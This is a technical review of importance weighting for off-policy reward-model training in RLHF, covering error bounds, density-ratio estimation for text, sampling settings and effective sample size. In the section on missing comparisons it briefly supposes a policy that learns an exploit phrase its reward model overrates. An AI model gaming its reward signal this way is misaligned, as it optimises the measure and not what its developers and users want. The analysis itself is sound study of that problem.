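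This argument applies only if the reward model is misspecified, as Ackermann and colleagues recognize. They write that equality typically holds only at the first training step, when the two policies are the same. But it also holds throughout training if one parameter setting is correct for both policies, as with the quadratic model of length.

The argument is weaker for the step from the reward model to the final policy. The setting θ* is the best fit for one particular policy, and a policy that fully optimizes against the resulting reward model will usually leave the region where that model is accurate. Ackermann and colleagues accept that corrected reward models need not lead to an optimal policy, and rely on experiments to show that the correction is useful.

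### What the error bound guarantees

Ackermann and colleagues prove that weighted training is consistent if the weights have a fixed maximum. Let θ̃ be the weighted estimate from N comparisons, W the largest possible pair weight, and C the largest possible loss on one pair. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L_π(θ̃) − L_π(θ*) ≤ 4W · R_N + W · C · √(2 ln(2/δ) / N).

R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well this type of model can fit random labels on N examples. Both R_N and the second term shrink as N grows, so the weighted estimate approaches the best achievable loss on the current policy's pairs. Setting W = 1 gives the bound for ordinary training without shift.

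With a large W, however, the bound guarantees nothing at realistic sample sizes. The excess loss cannot exceed C, so the bound is uninformative once its right-hand side reaches C. Ackermann and colleagues used 278,496 comparisons in their language experiments. With that many comparisons and δ = 0.05, the second term alone reaches C at W ≈ 194. A pair of responses totalling 100 tokens reaches this weight if the policy makes each token, on average, only 5.4 per cent more likely than the source policy did. At W = 10,000, bringing the second term below C takes more than 700 million comparisons.

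Weighting may still work when the bound is empty, because the bound uses W, the weight of the most extreme pair that could occur, and most pairs may have far smaller weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves a bound for neural networks in which the corresponding term grows with the root-mean-square weight. In the length example, the largest pair weight is 81 but the root-mean-square weight is 8.1. A later section explains effective sample size, which uses the same average to estimate how much information weighted data retain.

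Ackermann and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much worse the unweighted estimate θ̂ is than the weighted one. Let L₀ be the expected loss on the source policy's pairs. Their limit is the sum of two terms:

(a) = L_π(θ̂) − L₀(θ̂),

(b) = L₀(θ*) − L_π(θ*).

Term (a) can be negative when the two policies differ, although they state that both terms are always positive in that case. Term (a) compares one reward model's loss on two sets of pairs, and the current policy's pairs may be easier to judge. Suppose the policy now writes either excellent or terrible answers. The unweighted model might have a loss of 0.5 on the source's pairs and 0.4 on the policy's, while θ* has losses of 0.6 and 0.3. Then (a) is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and (b) is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

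Only the sum has a guaranteed sign. With unlimited data, θ̂ can be replaced by θ°, and rearranging the terms gives

(a) + (b) = [L_π(θ°) − L_π(θ*)] + [L₀(θ*) − L₀(θ°)].

Neither bracket can be negative, since θ* minimizes L_π and θ° minimizes L₀. If the model is well specified and θ° equals θ*, then (a) equals −(b), so either both are zero or one is negative.

Even a positive upper limit wouldn't prove that weighting helps, because the true difference can lie anywhere below it. In the example with excellent and terrible answers, the limit is 0.2 and the true difference is 0.1. With limited data the difference can even be negative, because the weighted estimate is noisier. The theoretical case for weighting therefore rests on the simpler inequality L_π(θ°) ≥ L_π(θ*), which this error in the derivation doesn't affect.

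### Do weights still matter in large neural networks?

A large network can often fit its whole training set, leaving no training errors for reweighting to redistribute. To test this case, Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, they had no clear effect on that number. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82 per cent of test labels on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78 per cent.

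The weights also had little effect when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5 per cent of the training labels, because the network could memorize the wrong labels too. Removing examples of one class did have a lasting effect.

The shape of the loss explains the fading. Let m be the margin, which for a reward model is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), or nearly e⁻ᵐ when m is large. A weight w changes this to

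w · e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − log w).

A weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 256, or about 5.5. Once a network ranks every training pair correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores, which also scales up the margins. A difference of 5.5 matters when typical margins are 2, but hardly at all when they are 500.

Xu and colleagues proved that, for linear models, if some setting of the parameters classifies every training example correctly, the weights change how fast training approaches the parameters' final direction but not the direction itself. The remaining difference shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so it can persist for a very long time. If no setting classifies every example correctly, the weights permanently determine the solution on the part of the data that the model can't separate.

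In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) traced the problem to the exponential tail of the usual loss and replaced it with a loss that falls like 1/m for large margins m. Doubling an example's weight w then has the same relative effect at a margin of 500 as at a margin of 5, because the ratios between examples' weighted losses, w/m, stay the same when all margins grow by the same factor. On two image datasets, this change raised the accuracy of weighted networks by up to 9 percentage points.

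However, the theoretically correct importance weight was no longer the best one. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of a dataset where one class is τ times as common as the other, the rare class needed a weight of about τ³ instead of τ. Replacing the usual Bradley–Terry likelihood with the new loss would also mean that a reward model's score differences no longer translate directly into preference probabilities.

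Other methods restore the effect by stopping the margins from growing. Early stopping worked in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The strength of the correction then depends on the penalty or the stopping time, neither of which is related to the shift between the two distributions.

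A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that the effect of importance weighting faded on artificial data and photographs. Like Byrd and Lipton, it weighted whole classes and left covariate shift for future work.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies a different effect, on which features a network learns. In its mathematical model, the reward depends on a single hidden direction among many input dimensions, which a two-layer network has to find. Each example is weighted by exp(observed reward/β), where β sets how strongly high rewards count. Without noise, this weight is proportional to the density ratio of the ideal policy, for a KL penalty of strength β, to the source policy.

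For some reward shapes, this weighting lets the network find the direction from far fewer examples, because it exposes a simpler statistical relation between input and reward. If β is too small, a few misleading examples with high rewards dominate. Higuchi and colleagues also analysed weights from an imperfect reward model and found that these amplify its errors. The weights in off-policy reward modelling could amplify errors in a similar way, since they come from a policy trained against an imperfect reward model. But the analysis uses random numerical inputs and direct reward labels, so it doesn't establish the same benefit for comparisons of text.

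### What this implies for one epoch of training

Developers commonly train reward models for only about one epoch, because further passes tend to overfit. The finding that the effect of reweighting fades with longer training is therefore limited evidence about reward models. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases. Practitioners usually train BERT for three or four epochs on such a task, but the networks trained with the most extreme importance weights took over 100 epochs to settle.

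Theory also gives a reason to expect weights to matter in the first epoch. Each comparison is new to the model, so the expected weighted gradient at every step equals the gradient of the loss on the current policy's pairs. This holds even if the network could eventually memorize the dataset. A network that stops after one epoch can also behave like a misspecified model, even if it could represent the preferences exactly with longer training.

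Noise is probably the larger problem. With plain gradient descent, a pair with a weight of 81 moves the parameters 81 times as far as it would with a weight of one, and training for one epoch leaves no later pass to correct a bad step. Ackermann and colleagues use AdamW, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. This limits the step from an isolated large weight but also shrinks the steps after it, so later comparisons count for less.

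All of this is inference from related settings. Byrd and Lipton, Wang and colleagues, and the 2025 replication weighted classes or groups of images and sentences, not pairs of responses. A direct test would train the same reward model with and without density-ratio weights for one, three and many epochs, and compare the resulting models' accuracy on the current policy's responses.

### Missing comparisons

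Zhang and colleagues give coverage and a stable labelling rule as the two formal assumptions behind importance weighting. For reward models, coverage means the old comparisons include the kinds of response the policy now produces.

Language models meet this requirement in theory, since no response has a probability of exactly zero, but a possible response may still be missing from the dataset. Suppose the policy has learned an exploit during training, such as a phrase that the reward model overrates, and now uses it in half its answers, while the source policy used it once in 10 million answers. The chance that the exploit never appears in 278,496 comparisons, or about 557,000 responses, is about 95 per cent. If it never appears, no term in the weighted loss includes it, and the reward model can go on overrating it.

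In the other 5 per cent of datasets, the exploit appears, usually once, with a response weight of about 5 million, so one labeller's choice would dominate training. The weighted loss is still correct on average over all datasets, but hardly any single dataset gives a useful estimate.

The average weight can reveal some of these gaps, because it should be about one. If the exploit is absent from the data, the weights cover only pairs in which neither answer uses it. Such pairs make up a quarter of the current policy's pairs, so the average weight falls to about 0.25. An average far below one is a warning, although the average of a few hundred thousand very uneven weights is unreliable.

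A correct model does not always need full coverage. In the length example, the quadratic model can predict the reward at 80 tokens from comparisons at only three lengths, such as 20, 40 and 60. It cannot do so if the data contain only 20- and 40-token answers. The correct formula, L − L²/100, and the formula 0.4L, under which longer answers are always better, both fit these comparisons perfectly. Every informative pair compares a 20-token answer with a 40-token one, so reweighting the pairs cannot help distinguish the two formulas.

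### Labellers who judge by a different standard

The second assumption is that labellers would judge the current policy's responses by the same standards as the old ones. It can fail if a developer hires new labellers, rewrites the instructions, or asks people to check facts they previously took on trust. Labellers' expectations may also change, so that after a week of reading long answers, a person may start to prefer concise ones.

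The pair weight isn't enough in such cases, because the label terms in its derivation don't cancel. Suppose the original labellers chose the longer of two answers 60 per cent of the time, and today's labellers would choose it 30 per cent of the time. Old comparisons that the longer answer won would need an extra factor of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and those that the shorter answer won would need 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. Without these factors, weighting makes the reward model fit the outdated preference more closely on the kinds of answers the policy now writes. The factors can't be computed from the policy's probabilities, and estimating them requires new labels.

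Labellers' mistakes don't violate the assumption if they are consistent. If labellers have always believed confident false statements, they judge by the same standard throughout, and training with exact weights reproduces their preference for such statements. Reweighting moves the reward model towards what labellers would choose, which may differ from what is true or useful.

Experiments with a gold reward model can't show how often the labelling standard changes. Ackermann and colleagues labelled their main training data with one fixed network, which always gives a pair the same label. Their main results therefore test the correction where the second assumption holds exactly. It may not hold for human labels.

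## How are the weights obtained when the responses are text?

Developers who still have the source model can calculate the importance weights exactly. A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens).

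The log of a response's importance weight is the sum of its token log-probabilities under the target policy minus the same sum under the source policy π₀. Adding the log weights of the two responses gives the log of the pair weight.

Suppose the four tokens of a response have log-probabilities of −0.9, −0.4, −1.4 and −0.1 under the policy, and −1.2, −0.5, −2.0 and −0.1 under the source. The sums are −2.8 and −3.8, so the log weight is 1.0. If the other response in the pair has a log weight of −0.4, the log pair weight is 0.6 and the pair weight is e^0.6, or about 1.8. The calculation has to stay in logarithms until the end. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a probability of about 10⁻⁵², which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

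Each model processes the finished response in a single pass and outputs the probability of every token, so neither has to generate text. The source's sums never change, so developers need to compute them only once, but they must recompute the policy's sums for every new version. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, computing the weights took about 10 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 42 minutes for training the reward model.

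Computing the weights exactly requires the original source model, or log-probabilities saved when it generated the responses. Both models must receive the prompt in the same form the source model did, including any system instructions. The summed log-probabilities must also include the token that ends the response, because otherwise the weights won't reflect changes in where the policy ends its responses.

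Both models should also split the text into the same tokens. They do so automatically in ordinary RLHF, because the policy starts as a copy of the source. If the tokenizers differ, the models' totals for the same text are still roughly comparable, but their values for individual tokens are not. The totals are slightly too low, because a model can usually produce the same text through several token sequences and the sum counts only one.

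Small numerical differences matter because they accumulate over tokens. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with slightly outdated responses, reports a KL divergence of about 0.001 between the policy's probabilities as computed by the training software and by the software that generated the text. If that is an average per token, the log weight of a pair with 200 tokens would typically be off by about 0.6, which changes the weight by a factor of almost two. Computing both models' probabilities with the same software should remove much of this error.

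### Temperature and truncation

The source's probabilities must be the ones the software actually used to draw the tokens. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) describes how common sampling settings change them. A temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, then rescales those. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales them in the same way.

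| Next token | Model's probability | Temperature 0.7 | Top-p with p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| fine | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| great | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

With a temperature other than one, the log-probability of a response becomes

Σₜ [(1/T) · log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) − log Σᵥ π(v | x, earlier tokens)^(1/T)],

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. The second term differs from position to position, so saving only the probabilities of the chosen tokens isn't enough to calculate it later. Temperature does leave every response possible, so exact weights can fully correct for it.

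Ackermann and colleagues sampled their comparison data at temperature 1.0 and the policy's training responses at 0.7, and evaluated the final policy at 0.01. Their paper defines the weight through the ratio π/π₀ but doesn't state a temperature for the numerator or the denominator. The denominator should use 1.0, because the labelled responses were sampled at that temperature. The numerator should use 0.7 if the reward model is meant to fit the responses it scores during PPO.

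With unmodified weights, the choice of temperature could matter a lot. Suppose the policy is still identical to the source, and every token in two 50-token responses comes from the distribution in the table. With a temperature of 1.0 in both the numerator and the denominator, every pair weight is exactly one. If the numerator uses 0.7 instead, the log pair weight has a mean of −2.6 and a standard deviation of 2.4. A pair one standard deviation above the mean then counts about 120 times as much as a pair one standard deviation below it. Ackermann and colleagues raised their weights to the power of 0.001, which shrinks this factor to 1.005, so the temperature can hardly have affected their results.

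Truncation by top-p or top-k causes a different problem because it makes some responses impossible. The earlier argument that every response has a probability above zero applies to the model's own distribution but not to a truncated one. In an experiment by Wang, Steeves and Liu with top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95, the kept tokens had 99 per cent of the probability on average. If the share is 0.99 at every position, an untruncated response of 100 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of containing only kept tokens, and a pair of such responses has a 13 per cent chance. A source that used these settings could therefore not have produced the other 87 per cent of untruncated pairs.

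To bound the reward error, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) rules this situation out by assuming that the policy never produces anything with zero probability under the reward model's training distribution.

The practical harm may be smaller than these figures suggest, since a response with one unusual word is often otherwise ordinary. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell top-p samples from ordinary samples of the same model, and it was right only 51 per cent of the time. The missing responses matter more if policy training makes a formerly excluded token common, because the old comparisons contain no example of it in that position.

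Truncation also changes the weights of responses that remain possible. The source's true probability for such a response is its probability before truncation divided by the kept share at each position. Omitting this division makes the weight too large, by a factor that grows with length. With a kept share of 0.99 at each position, the omission overweights a 200-token response by a factor of 4.5 relative to a 50-token one. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, returns probabilities from before truncation by default, so this mistake is easy to make.

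*Stale but Stable* describes two remedies from policy training. The trainer can apply the same truncation when it computes the policy's probabilities, or the developers can turn truncation off during generation. For a reward model, the first remedy gives well-defined weights but changes the target to a policy that may use only the tokens the source kept. Generating the compared responses without truncation avoids the problem.

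Developers may not know which sampling settings they used. Wang, Steeves and Liu surveyed frameworks and published recipes for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Of the 55 that disclosed their training sampler, 7 used truncation or a changed temperature without correcting for it. Some had taken these settings from framework defaults or configuration files.

### Responses from several models or unknown ones

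Dividing by the probability from the model that wrote each response is correct, but when all the source models are available, it is usually better to divide by their mixture,

m(y | x) = Σₖ sₖ · mₖ(y | x),

where sₖ is the share of responses from model k. Suppose two models each wrote half of the responses, and a particular response has a probability of 0.001 under the first, 0.03 under the second and 0.02 under the policy. Its weight would be 20 if the first model wrote it and 0.67 if the second did. The mixture weight is 0.02/0.0155, or 1.29, in both cases. This is exactly the average of the two separate weights, allowing for how likely each model is to have written the response. The mixture therefore gives the same correction on average with less variation.

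For pairs of responses, the mixture has to reflect how the dataset combined the models. If a model was chosen independently for each response, the denominator is m(y₁ | x) · m(y₂ | x). If each pair came from two different models, the denominator is an average of mⱼ(y₁ | x) · mₖ(y₂ | x) over the model combinations used.

Some source models are unknown, deleted, or available only through a commercial service that doesn't give the probability of a supplied text. Leaving out the denominator, as weighted preference optimization does, amounts to assuming that the source was equally likely to produce every response. A more plausible substitute for the denominator is the probability from a language model fine-tuned on the dataset's responses. With enough data, a model fitted to responses from several sources approximates their mixture.

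Small errors in this stand-in again accumulate. If it underestimates the log-probability by 0.02 per token, the weight of a pair with 200 tokens is too large by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The stand-in will also assign too high a probability to responses it has memorized, which makes their weights too small. Developers can avoid this by splitting the data and scoring each part with a model trained on the other parts.

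*How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (2024) argues that fitting two distributions separately and dividing one by the other hardly works for language, because the errors accumulate. The objection is weaker here because the policy's probabilities are known and only the source distribution has to be fitted.

### Estimating the ratio from samples

Other methods estimate the ratio directly, without a probability for either part. They need old responses and new ones from the current policy, but no new labels. The most common method trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier gives response y a probability c(x, y) of coming from the current policy, Bayes' rule gives

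π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) = [c(x, y) / (1 − c(x, y))] · (n₀ / n₁),

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of old and new responses in its training data. With equal numbers, c = 0.8 corresponds to a ratio of 4. With twice as many old responses as new ones, it corresponds to 8.

The formula assumes that the two sets have the same prompts. If the prompts have changed, the classifier's ratio also includes the prompt ratio d₁(x)/d₀(x). Multiplying the ratios of two responses then counts the prompt ratio twice, so the product has to be divided by an estimate of it from a second classifier, trained on prompts alone. A classifier trained on whole pairs estimates the full pair weight in one step and can also account for uneven selection of pairs in the dataset.

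An accurate classifier can still give the wrong ratio, because the ratio depends on the exact probability. Raising c from 0.99 to 0.999 hardly changes the classifier's accuracy but raises the ratio from 99 to 999. *Improving Maximum Likelihood Training for Text Generation with Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) notes that classifiers' probabilities are typically poorly calibrated and recommends fitting the ratio directly.

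Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, review two established ways to do this. Let r be a model of the ratio, and let E₀ and E₁ be averages over old and new responses. The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) maximizes

E₁[log r], subject to E₀[r] = 1.

This makes the reweighted old distribution as close as possible to the new one in KL divergence. Least-squares importance fitting minimizes

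½ E₀[r²] − E₁[r],

which equals half the average squared error of r plus a constant. The unknown true ratio disappears from the calculation because its product with r, averaged over old responses, is simply the average of r over new ones. Squaring the errors gives the largest ratios the most influence. An error of 1,000 on a ratio of 10,000 counts as much as a million errors of 1.

Enabe and Provasi also force their estimated ratios to reproduce known averages. For text, the weighted average length of the old responses should equal the average length of the policy's responses, and similar checks work for any feature a program can measure. These checks are also useful for exact weights, since a large mismatch can reveal a wrong sampling setting.

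### Relative ratios

A ratio is easier to estimate if it has an upper limit. The relative ratio achieves this by dividing the policy's probability by a mixture that already contains the policy. If the policy's share of the mixture is a, and w is the ordinary weight, the relative weight is

w / (a · w + 1 − a),

which never exceeds 1/a. With a = 0.1, weights of 1/3, 1, 5 and 10,000 become 0.36, 1, 3.6 and 9.99.

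Ackermann and colleagues used this formula with a = 0.1, which they write as α = 0.9 because their α is the source's share. They applied it to exact probabilities, to reduce variance, and then raised the result to the power of 0.001. The relative ratio made almost no difference on top of that, as the win rate was 74.4 per cent with it and 74.3 per cent without it.

Relative weights would be exactly right if a fraction *a* of the comparisons came from the current policy. If all the comparisons are old, the weights are too small for responses that the policy strongly favours.

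Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, use the relative ratio only as an intermediate step. They estimate it from samples, cap the estimate slightly below its maximum, and convert it back into an ordinary ratio. If φ is the relative ratio, the conversion is

w = (1 − a) · φ / (1 − a · φ).

The cap is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors when the relative ratio is near its maximum. With a = 0.5, a relative ratio of 1.98 converts to a weight of 99, while 1.99 converts to 199.

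Liu, Fan and colleagues prove that regression with these weights can be nearly as accurate as the best possible method, even when the true ratio has no upper limit. The number of unlabelled examples has to grow as a power of the number of labelled ones. If that power were 2, ten times as many comparisons would require a hundred times as many unlabelled responses, which a language model can easily generate. The larger obstacle is that the proof requires the relative ratio to be a smooth function of the input. It may not be smooth for text, where replacing one word can change the ratio sharply.

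### Why classifiers struggle when the policy has moved far

*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) found that ratio estimates from classifiers become unreliable once the KL divergence between the two distributions exceeds about 20 nats. The paper calls this failure a density chasm. The classifier can separate the two sets of samples almost perfectly without estimating the ratio well, so training does little to improve the estimate.

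A simple model explains the threshold. If the log ratio follows a normal distribution, even the best possible classifier makes errors at a rate of

Φ(−√(KL / 2)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At 20 nats the rate is 0.08 per cent, or about 16 errors in 20,000 responses. At 80 nats, roughly the largest divergence in one of Ackermann and colleagues' graphs, it is about one in 8 billion. A training set would then contain no response that looks as if it might belong to either set. The classifier can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident, which pushes the estimated ratios towards zero for old responses and infinity for new ones. Reweighting depends on the relative sizes of the ratios for the old responses, and the classifier has little evidence about those.

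Adding data improves the estimate very slowly. In a one-dimensional example, Rhodes and colleagues compared a very narrow normal distribution with a wide one. With 10,000 samples and only one parameter to fit, the classifier's estimate was still far off. Multiplying the sample size by a constant factor reduced the error by only a roughly constant amount.

Text from different language models can be easy to separate. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished the base version of Qwen2.5 7B from its instruction-tuned version with 96.8 per cent accuracy. On four instruction-tuned models from different companies it reached 96.3 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Limiting the answers to one short paragraph reduced this to 93.0 per cent, and forbidding special formatting reduced it to 91.4. Shuffling the words made little difference, so much of the signal comes from word choice. The first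 token alone gave an accuracy of about 50 per cent.

These figures probably overstate the difficulty early in policy training, when the policy still resembles its source. Sun and colleagues' classifier was only 63 per cent accurate at distinguishing the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. *Beyond Via* (2026) found accuracies of about 80 to 90 per cent for pairs of models that had polished the same scientific abstracts, and reported that the differences between models were narrowing.

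A classifier may also stop learning once it has found an easy clue. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) describes this for images, where a network that separates pictures from random noise nearly stops updating before it has learned much about the pictures. If a policy has started to open nearly every answer with "Certainly", a classifier could separate most responses by that word alone. It would then give a large weight to any old response that begins with the word, whatever follows. Length could have the same effect. Both features belong in the true ratio, but an estimate that reflects nothing else is wrong.

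### Intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues' solution, telescoping, replaces one easy classification with several harder ones. They construct intermediate distributions p₁, p₂ and so on between the policy and the source, and estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours. The overall ratio is the product

π/π₀ = (π/p₁) · (p₁/p₂) · … · (pₘ/π₀).

If 80 nats divided evenly into eight steps, each step would cover 10 nats, although the KL divergences of the steps don't generally sum to the total. With the same 10,000 samples, telescoping recovered the ratio in the one-dimensional example almost exactly.

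For discrete data, Rhodes and colleagues create the intermediate samples by combining parts of two examples. With text, joining the first half of one answer to the second half of another would often produce nonsense, which a classifier could easily tell from both originals. Versions of the policy saved during training would be better intermediates, because each writes coherent text. However, these versions also provide exact probabilities, so classifiers are needed only for the step between the earliest version and an unknown source.

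*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) identifies a weakness in telescoping. Each classifier trains only on samples from two neighbouring distributions, but computing the product means applying it to samples from the two ends of the chain. In an example with two well-separated normal distributions and three intermediates, every classifier was accurate on its own training distribution but inaccurate at the ends. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed the mismatch but found no harm from it in their experiments. They suggested that the classifiers generalized because they shared most of their parameters.

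Srivastava and colleagues instead train a single classifier on all the distributions at once. If hᵢ(x, y) is its output for distribution i, before conversion to probabilities and with equal numbers of samples, the log ratio between any two distributions is

log [pᵢ(y | x) / pⱼ(y | x)] = hᵢ(x, y) − hⱼ(x, y).

This design would suit preference data from several unavailable models. One classifier could have a class for the policy and one for each source model, and its outputs would give the policy's ratio to each source model and to their mixture. The intermediate distributions still have to overlap with the two being compared, and the method offers no general way to produce text from such distributions.

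### Estimating the ratio in a smaller representation

A classifier has an easier task if it is given a short numerical summary of each response instead of the full text. Jiao and colleagues learn such a summary from the labelled source data, then use it with a classifier to estimate the weights. If the summary keeps everything that affects the label, the weights still give the correct loss on the target.

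The weight in the representation is the average of the exact weights of all old inputs that share that representation. Suppose the source opened half of its answers with "Certainly" and half with "Of course", and the policy now uses them 90 and 10 per cent of the time. The exact weights then contain factors of 1.8 and 0.2. If the representation ignores the opening, both kinds of answer get the average factor of 1. Averaging never increases the variance of the weights.

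Jiao and colleagues also prove that the amount of data needed depends on the size of the representation, not the original input. In their bounds, the error shrinks as n^(−β/(2β + d)), where n is the number of examples, β measures how smooth the functions are, and d is the number of dimensions. With β = 2 and d = 10, halving this bound takes 128 times as much data. With d = 1,000, it takes 2⁵⁰² times as much, which is impossible.

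These gains depend on what the representation discards. Suppose it records an answer's topic and tone but not whether its arithmetic is correct, and policy training has made confident wrong answers more common. Old correct answers and new wrong ones then have similar representations but would get different labels, so no weight based on the representation can correct the reward model. Jiao and colleagues' bound includes a separate term for this kind of information loss.

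The internal features of an ordinary reward model would be a convenient representation, but the model learned them from the source policy's responses, so they may omit the feature that the policy later exploits. A general-purpose text embedding is less tied to the old labels, but it may keep more stylistic detail than the weights need.

### Exact and estimated ratios compared

Enabe and Provasi divide the error of a weighted loss into two parts. The first is a bias from using the wrong ratio:

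E₀[(true ratio − estimated ratio) · loss].

More labelled comparisons don't reduce this bias unless the ratio also becomes more accurate. The second part of the error is random and comes from having a limited number of comparisons. It grows when a few weights are much larger than the rest. Using the exact ratio removes the bias but can make the random error very large.

| Method | Data and models needed | Main source of bias | Variance of the weights |
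|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio | Source model and its sampling settings | Wrong settings or numerical error | Very high for long responses |
| Fitted stand-in for the source | Old responses | Errors that accumulate over tokens | Similar to exact, plus fitting error |
| Classifier, KLIEP or least squares on text | Old responses and new unlabelled ones | Too little overlap between the two sets | Depends on the fitted model |
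| Relative ratio | Exact or estimated probabilities | Too little weight on responses the policy strongly favours | Limited by the cap |
| Ratio in a representation | Labelled old responses and new unlabelled ones | Relevant features that the representation omits | No higher than exact, if estimated well |

If the source is known, the ratio can be calculated directly from the two models, so estimating it with a classifier adds error and is worthwhile only to average out irrelevant variation. If the source is unknown, a developer could fit a stand-in for it, calculate the policy's ratio to the stand-in exactly, and use a classifier only for the remaining difference between the stand-in and the real data. That difference should be much smaller than the difference between the source and a fully trained policy.

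No published experiment appears to have trained a reward model with estimated ratios. *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* estimates ratios between language model outputs with a classifier, but uses them to train a model to imitate example answers. Jiao and colleagues, Liu, Fan and colleagues, and Enabe and Provasi study general prediction problems. Ackermann and colleagues had exact probabilities for all their comparisons.

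## How quickly do extreme weights use up the data?

Even with exact importance weights, a few heavily weighted comparisons can dominate a dataset. Effective sample size (ESS) measures how far this has gone. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, use the standard formula:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size is n when all n weights are equal, and close to 1 when one weight is far larger than all the others together. Ten comparisons, nine with weight 1 and one with weight 11, have an effective sample size of 20²/130, or about 3. As long as the weights are only weakly related to the gradients, a weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average over as many examples as the effective sample size.

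Exact weights average one, so in a large dataset the share of the data that remains is close to 1/E₀[w²], where E₀ is the average under the source. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, this share is 35 per cent for single responses and 12 per cent for pairs. The second figure is the square of the first because the two responses in a pair are independent and their weights multiply. In the example with answer lengths, where the root-mean-square pair weight was 8.1, 1.5 per cent of the data remains.

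### Products of many small ratios

These examples have three or four possible responses. Weights for real text are more extreme because the weight of a response is the product of one probability ratio per token.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the variance of this product grows with each additional stretch of text on which the two models differ. If the token ratios are independent, the average squared weight of the response is the product of the average squared token ratios, so the remaining share of the data shrinks exponentially with length.

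Suppose each token's log ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a typical token is about 10 per cent more or less likely under the policy than under the source. For pairs of 50-token responses, about 37 per cent of the data remains, falling to 14 per cent at 100 tokens and 1.8 per cent at 200. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.2 reduces the share at 100 tokens to 0.03 per cent.

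### A model with normally distributed log weights

The log weight of a response is a sum of many small token terms, so it is often roughly normal. This suggests a simple model that needs only the KL divergence. Suppose the log weight is normal with variance v under the source. Its mean must then be −v/2, because the weights average one. Under the policy, the log weight has the same variance and a mean of +v/2. That mean is by definition the KL divergence D of the policy from the source, so v = 2D.

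The log weight of a pair is the sum of two such terms and has variance 4D. Its average square is then exp(4D), and the share of the data that remains is

1/E₀[w²] = exp(−4D).

The table applies the formula to a dataset the size of Ackermann and colleagues', with 278,496 comparisons.

| Policy's KL divergence from the source (nats per response) | Share remaining | Effective number of comparisons |
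|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 187,000 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 37,700 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 5,100 |
| 2 | 0.03% | 93 |
| 3 | 0.0006% | 1.7 |

RLHF runs go much further than this, to about 80 nats in one of Ackermann and colleagues' graphs and more than 200 in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. The weights for the last reward model in a run come from an earlier policy that has moved less, but even a tenth of that 80, or 8 nats, is well beyond the end of the table. Ackermann and colleagues used unmodified weights only in a two-dimensional toy problem, not in their language experiments.

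### How far the normal model can be trusted

Two policies at the same KL divergence can have very different weights, so the formula exp(−4D) does not always hold. Best-of-n sampling has less extreme weights than the normal model's, because they never exceed n. With n = 100, the divergence is 3.6 nats. If the target were the best of 100 source responses, about 110 of the 278,496 comparisons would effectively remain, compared with fewer than one under the normal model.

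However, the KL divergence limits how mild the weights can be. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a paper on simulating rare events, restates the general inequality that the average squared weight is at least the exponential of the KL divergence. The divergence for a pair is 2D, so the remaining share is at most exp(−2D), however the weights are distributed. At 8 nats, this caps the effective number of comparisons at 0.03. A single dataset always has an effective sample size of at least 1, so a figure below 1 means that the dataset is too small to contain the weights that matter.

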